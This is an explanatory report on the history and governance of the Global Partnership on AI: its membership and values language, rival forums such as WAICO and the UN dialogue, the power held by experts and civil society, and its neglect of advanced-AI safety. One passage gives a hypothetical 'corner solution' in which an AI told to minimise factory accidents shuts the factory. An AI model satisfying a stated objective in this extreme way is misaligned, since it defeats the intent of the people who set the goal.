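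The two concerns have since become harder to separate. In June 2026 France invited the heads of several AI companies to the G7 summit at Évian, where common standards were again under discussion. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, was wary of letting American firms write the standards because he saw dependence on an ally as the problem. He told Politico that owning and enforcing standards was a way to "become unassailable" in other countries (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026).

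### From "democratic values" to "shared values"

Backovsky and Bryson write that talk of liberal democracy quickly lost favour inside GPAI as Singapore took a leading role. Singapore contributed its expertise in digital governance and helped with outreach to countries such as Türkiye and Egypt. It was a founding member, and Freedom House rates it "partly free", so GPAI never consisted purely of liberal democracies.

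The public documents changed more slowly. GPAI's FAQ still referred to "shared democratic values" in November 2021. A year later, the mission statement in GPAI's revised terms of reference mentioned human rights, inclusion, diversity and gender equality, but not democracy. The summary of the February 2026 Council meeting, which Singapore co-chaired, referred to expanding "on the basis of shared values" and did not mention democracy. In it, GPAI also welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members.

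Singapore's influence is a plausible cause, but GPAI also wanted more members from outside the West, and language about democracy would have put some of them off. Saudi Arabia's admission matters more than the wording because it shows that a country can meet GPAI's conditions without being a democracy. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy that Freedom House classes as "not free", and every existing member had to agree to let it in. China's continued absence is therefore hard to explain by its political system alone. Rivalry with the United States is a better explanation, together with China's growing interest in an organisation of its own.

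### Rival and universal forums

The idea of a democratic front persisted after Joe Biden became president. His commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a technology conference, "We can't let China write the rules around AI", Fromer and Klein reported in the South China Morning Post.

Other governments were more willing to include China. It took part in the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and signed the declaration there, which had 28 signatory countries according to Courthouse News. In February 2025 China also signed the Paris summit's *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive*, as did GPAI members such as Canada, Australia and Brazil, though the United States did not. Signing a general declaration is much easier than running projects together, but these summits showed that GPAI's members could discuss AI with China and agree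 on a text.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) based in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other international initiatives and laws on AI, including GPAI. They scored each for its emphasis on different principles, then subtracted the total for rights and safety from the total for sovereignty, development and openness. WAICO scored +2 and GPAI −1. They also classed GPAI as "values-gated", whereas WAICO was to be open to any sovereign state, with no test of values.

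The scores are a rough guide, because three of the five authors work in the same department at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they judged WAICO by what China had promised, while most of the bodies they compared it with already existed. They acknowledged how little of WAICO existed, giving it one point out of five for its formal structure, compared with four for GPAI.

WAICO's first group of signatories did not look universal either. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, far fewer than belonged to GPAI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarised a private discussion among officials and experts later that month. Speakers noted that no Western countries and few African ones had taken part, and described the event as more about optics than clear commitments. WAICO has no values test for membership,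 but this has not been enough to attract Western members.

Guey and colleagues see WAICO as a case of dissatisfied states building a new institution to challenge existing ones. GPAI's membership may have contributed to that dissatisfaction, but it was probably not decisive. China already had a seat in the G20 and at the UN, and it still wanted an organization it could lead.

The United States has also kept building coalitions without China, now with less emphasis on democracy. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The initiative had 24 signatories after a second summit in June 2026. Some participants in the July discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would push other countries to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

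The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance was an attempt to avoid that choice. It met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 member states, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. It received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. In Tanner and colleagues' summary, some participants saw the dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The United States took part only at working level. The dialogue has a mandate for just one more session, in New York in May 2027.

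A forum open to every country still depends heavily on the United States and China. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the two cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving AI models that anyone can download. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. GPAI could not have provided that channel, because China is still not a member.

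## Governments, experts and civil society, and the place of advanced-AI safety

GPAI's members also had to decide how much power to share with people outside government. An early draft, the French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, put industry, scientists and civil society on the steering committee alongside states and had an annual high-level meeting set the direction. GPAI kept roughly this arrangement, in which ministers had the final say even though outsiders appeared to have a generous role.

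### How a project moved through GPAI

The Responsible AI group's first project shows how much the experts could do on their own in 2020. The fifteen founders had designated the group's 30 experts, except those UNESCO recommended. On 25 August the experts decided for themselves to review existing initiatives on responsible AI, to avoid duplicating others' work in later projects. Nine of them volunteered to judge the bids for the work and supervise the winner, The Future Society. Its staff received more than 400 comments on their drafts and sent the finished review to CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that Canada and Quebec had promised to fund.

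Governments had more control over the work that followed. GPAI said in 2021 that the Council and the Steering Committee directed the working groups' topics "based on input" from the experts. Under the GPAI terms of reference of November 2022, each working group proposed projects once a year. The Steering Committee consulted the group about any changes and turned the proposals into a work plan, which officials from all the member governments then approved. Ministers approved the broader themes and discussed the finished work.

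Under the 2022 rules, members could pay into a common pool or support a particular project through the centres. The rules also gave governments another veto. If a planned collaboration involved outside funds or other significant support, the centre had to tell the members in advance, and any one of them could stop it by objecting. GPAI expected its unpaid experts to pay for their own travel or find someone who would, which was presumably easier for an IBM employee than for someone from a small charity.

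At Montreal, ministers had the experts' reports and plans, but no finished practical projects. At least two of the Responsible AI group's five planned committees led to projects. One project, a strategy for using AI responsibly for the environment, appears in GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021). The other, on the governance of social media, was still running in 2024.

### What six seats were worth

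The Steering Committee had six non-government members and five government members, but "non-government" covered much more than civil society. The 2022 rules reserved one seat each for science, industry, civil society, trade unions, international organisations and the chair of the experts. The 2020 committee was probably similar. Its co-chair, Shields, ran a company, and she mentioned in her Montreal speech that Christina Colclough had just won the trade-union seat. If the other seats followed the later pattern, civil society had one of the eleven votes, or two if trade unions are counted as civil society.

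By 2022 governments had gained a sixth seat. If anyone objected, a decision needed a two-thirds majority, or eight of the twelve members. The experts could block a work plan by voting together, but they needed the support of at least two governments to pass one. Any plan that passed still needed the member governments' approval.

Civil society was also a small minority in the working groups for which GPAI published a breakdown. In the Responsible AI group, 63% of members (about 19 people) came from universities and research institutes, 17% (about five) from companies, 13% (about four) from non-profits and 7% (about two) from the public sector, according to the GPAI report for Montreal. The pandemic subgroup's 21 members included 13 academics, three people from companies, three from the public sector, one from an international organisation and one from a non-profit, according to GPAI's summary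 for the summit. Non-profits held about five of the 51 places in the two groups.

The few civil society participants included serious critics of the industry, such as Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, and Julie Owono of Internet Sans Frontières, which campaigns for freedom of expression online. Staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, IBM and the defence company Thales also took part. Many academics are also critical of technology companies, so the figures do not show that industry dominated.

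In 2020, the co-chairs of GPAI's Responsible AI working group, Bengio and Chatila, complained that its membership was unbalanced. They wanted a lower proportion of academics, more women than the existing 40%, and more members from the Global South. The group's members were based in 17 countries, none of them in Africa. The Future Society's *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI* (2020) found a similar geographic imbalance across the field, with 1.4% of the 214 initiatives it catalogued coming from Africa and over 58% from Europe and North America. It recommended that GPAI work with organisations such as UNESCO to gather the views of marginalised groups, and the co-chairs adopted the idea.

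### Bryson's account

Joanna Bryson was a member of the Responsible AI group. Backovsky and Bryson's 2023 account is much harsher than anything the co-chairs wrote, and it has the benefit of three years' hindsight.

In their experience, bodies such as the UN and the London think tank Chatham House bring experts together briefly, ask them many questions and then write the policy themselves. GPAI did almost the opposite. Experts in most countries were isolated from the authorities that had nominated them. GPAI told them to choose their own problems and work on them for as long as they were willing to volunteer. At first it was unclear what they were supposed to produce, but they ended up producing reports.

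Backovsky and Bryson write that at the first two annual meetings, including Montreal, the experts were "overqualified passive members of an audience", cut off from the governments they were meant to advise. Japan improved this when it hosted the 2022 meeting. They also complain that the Steering Committee selected projects "entirely opaquely". They say that even working group chairs had little control over resources, and that very few people received a disproportionate share of the money and speaking slots.

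Bryson is only one witness, and she cared about AI governance, a subject the committee had kept the experts from working on. That may have influenced her view. She and Backovsky acknowledge that some experts thrived and that some of the work was excellent.

GPAI's documents support parts of the account. The Responsible AI group chose its own first problem. Bengio and Chatila wrote in 2020 that its members acted "with full independence" from the governments that had designated them. They meant this as a strength, but it could easily leave an expert with nobody in government to talk to. The 2022 rules required the secretariat to set up a way for members and experts to communicate, and called for working groups to hold workshops for interested governments. These instructions suggest that contact had not been good.

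There is less evidence on project selection. The 2022 rules set no criteria for choosing among proposals, which fits Bryson's complaint. The choice of The Future Society in 2020 was more open, with a public call and two rounds of evaluation by named experts, but that was a working group hiring a contractor, not the Steering Committee choosing a project. Some experts did speak at Montreal, including those on the education panel, but most of the others may still have only listened.

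Backovsky and Bryson also disliked GPAI's later move towards self-nominated experts, because these people had even less connection to a government. The change had an advantage for civil society, since an organisation could now put someone forward without a government's support. GPAI took 15 such experts in 2021. The Steering Committee selected them, but the Council had to approve them, so governments could still refuse a critic.

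### Observers without a vote

Participants from outside government lost their votes when GPAI merged with the OECD in 2024. Under the GPAI concept note, business, civil society, trade unions and the co-chairs of the expert groups attend the Plenary as observers, "without decision-making powers". They also belong to the new Steering Group and can propose projects there, but that group only prepares decisions for the Plenary. Member governments nominate the experts and the secretariat can invite more, but the note has no procedure for experts to nominate themselves.

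In return, civil society and the experts' co-chairs got better access to governments. They can now take part in discussions with them at least twice a year, and stakeholder groups also attend the ministers' meetings. Bryson's main complaint about the early meetings was that experts had no such contact. The old votes gave them fairly little power, so the exchange may even be good for experts whom governments want to hear, but it is worse for groups whose views governments would rather ignore, because those groups can no longer help block a plan.

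The AI summits that began in 2023 have the same weakness, more severely. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox", in which civil society is increasingly invited to speak but has little chance to set the agenda. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, civil society could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke. The summits also have no permanent secretariat, and each host decides whom to include, whereas GPAI's observers know they will be invited to the next meeting.

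### What the experts brought to Montreal

The working groups' 2020 reports were about AI that people were already using or might soon use. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020), by 27 experts, called for data for AI to be collected, shared and deleted in ways consistent with human rights. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020), by another 27 experts, examined real cases of AI in workplaces and how to protect job quality and workers' health and safety. The innovation group looked for ways to turn research into products, and the pandemic subgroup catalogued tools against COVID-19.

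Advanced-AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from highly capable systems, including loss of human control and catastrophic misuse. It would have belonged with the Responsible AI group, but the group's Montreal report does not discuss it. The word "safety" occurs twice in the report, in a list of things an audit of an AI system might measure and in a quotation of the OECD's principles. Bengio and Chatila warned that AI could hurt people if others developed or used it "in careless or devious ways", but their examples were prejudice, exclusion and manipulation on social media. Their long-term plans covered inclusion, peace, hunger and funding for socially useful AI.

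The Future Society's review came closer to addressing advanced-AI safety. Its shortlist of 30 initiatives included the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers agreed on at a conference in California in 2017. Their "Longer-Term Issues" section covers catastrophic risks and AI systems that improve themselves. The shortlist also included a programme on safety-critical AI at the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, universities and charities. The programme had so far prioritised healthcare, finance and self-driving vehicles, so it was mostly about ordinary reliability.

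One of the review's nine recommendations touched on a technical problem that worries safety researchers. The Future Society wanted governments to agree on ways of measuring AI systems, including how far a system "behaves as expected and avoids corner solutions". A corner solution is an extreme answer that satisfies the stated objective and neglects everything else. For example, an AI system told to minimise a factory's accidents might shut the factory. Another proposed measure was how safely a system could explore a problem, since a system that learns by trial and error can do damage while it learns. But the co-chairs chose three of the review's four areas of recommendations as the most pertinent, and left out the one with these measures.

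The Future Society's method for choosing priorities would also have made it hard for advanced-AI safety to become one. The organisation recommended that GPAI structure its work around the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and ask, among other things, whether an issue was already high on agendas worldwide and whether AI could help solve it. These questions are sensible for climate change or antibiotics but work badly for a danger that comes from AI itself and that few governments are yet discussing. However, the same recommendation asked GPAI to look for early signs of emerging problems, and a yearly search of that kind could have added advanced-AI safety later.

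The omission was not due to ignorance, since the group's members included Jack Clark of OpenAI and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, whose companies were both trying to build highly capable AI. Stuart Russell, whose 2019 book was about keeping such systems under human control, was an observer.

### Criticism at the time and afterwards

*PAI vs. GPAI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about advanced AI, contains one of the bluntest early judgements of GPAI. Max Daniel started the thread to ask for help in telling GPAI from the Partnership on AI. It probably dates from 2020 or 2021, because fewer than half of the OECD's members had joined GPAI by then. One comment described the Partnership on AI as mainly a way for companies to contribute to beneficial AI and get good publicity, and GPAI as "a diplomatic apparatus, for Trudeau and Macron to influence the conversation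 surrounding AI".

The comment fairly describes how GPAI began and who held power in it, but it understates the role of the experts, who chose their first project without asking either leader. The commenter gave no evidence, introduced the claim with "I think", and did not accuse GPAI of neglecting safety.

The neglect is much easier to see in hindsight. In 2020 research on advanced AI was still a small field. GovAI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had a core team of nine researchers. Its annual report for 2020 lists a chapter on policy for superintelligent AI and a submission to the European Commission's consultation on AI, but none of the group's own publications listed there are about GPAI. Even sympathetic researchers had doubts about the arguments. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI said that year that the classic case for catastrophic accidents often relied on vague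 concepts and toy thought experiments, though he still thought the work was valuable.

GPAI's defenders can also point out that it did what its members had agreed. In their launch statement, reprinted by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, the founders named the four themes and asked the experts to look at COVID-19 in the short term. Biased algorithms and disinformation were already causing harm, and people were dying in the pandemic. A new body with unpaid experts and a few months to prepare could not cover everything.

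This is a good reason not to make advanced AI the priority, but a weaker reason to leave it out entirely. Every member had endorsed the OECD principles, which say that AI systems should be robust and safe throughout their lifecycle, including when people misuse them, so the subject was within GPAI's remit. The exclusion of defence would have ruled out some work on misuse, and paragraph 2.7 might have ruled out proposals for new rules, but neither prevented a study of how to test whether a system does what its designers intend. The group was planning five committees, and some of its members could have staffed a sixth.

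Advanced-AI safety did not become prominent after the pandemic eased, either. OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group* page lists eight documents, seven of them from December 2024. They cover social media, hate speech in India, pandemic modelling, cutting emissions, transparency in government and similar topics, but none is about losing control of highly capable systems. The list does not include all the work of GPAI's other groups. But in mid-2024 the OECD's own network had expert groups on AI futures, AI incidents, and risk and accountability, while GPAI still had the four themes of 2020.

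### Where governments took up the subject

Governments together turned to advanced AI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. According to Hickok and colleagues, that summit and the next two, in Seoul and Paris, focused on the risks of the most capable models, safety research and public-interest AI. Few people from civil society took part at Bletchley, so GPAI had been more open to them than that summit was, at least formally.

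Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to reduce them. Independent experts write it, with advice from a panel nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Bengio, who had co-chaired GPAI's Responsible AI group in 2020, chaired the first full edition, which came out in January 2025.
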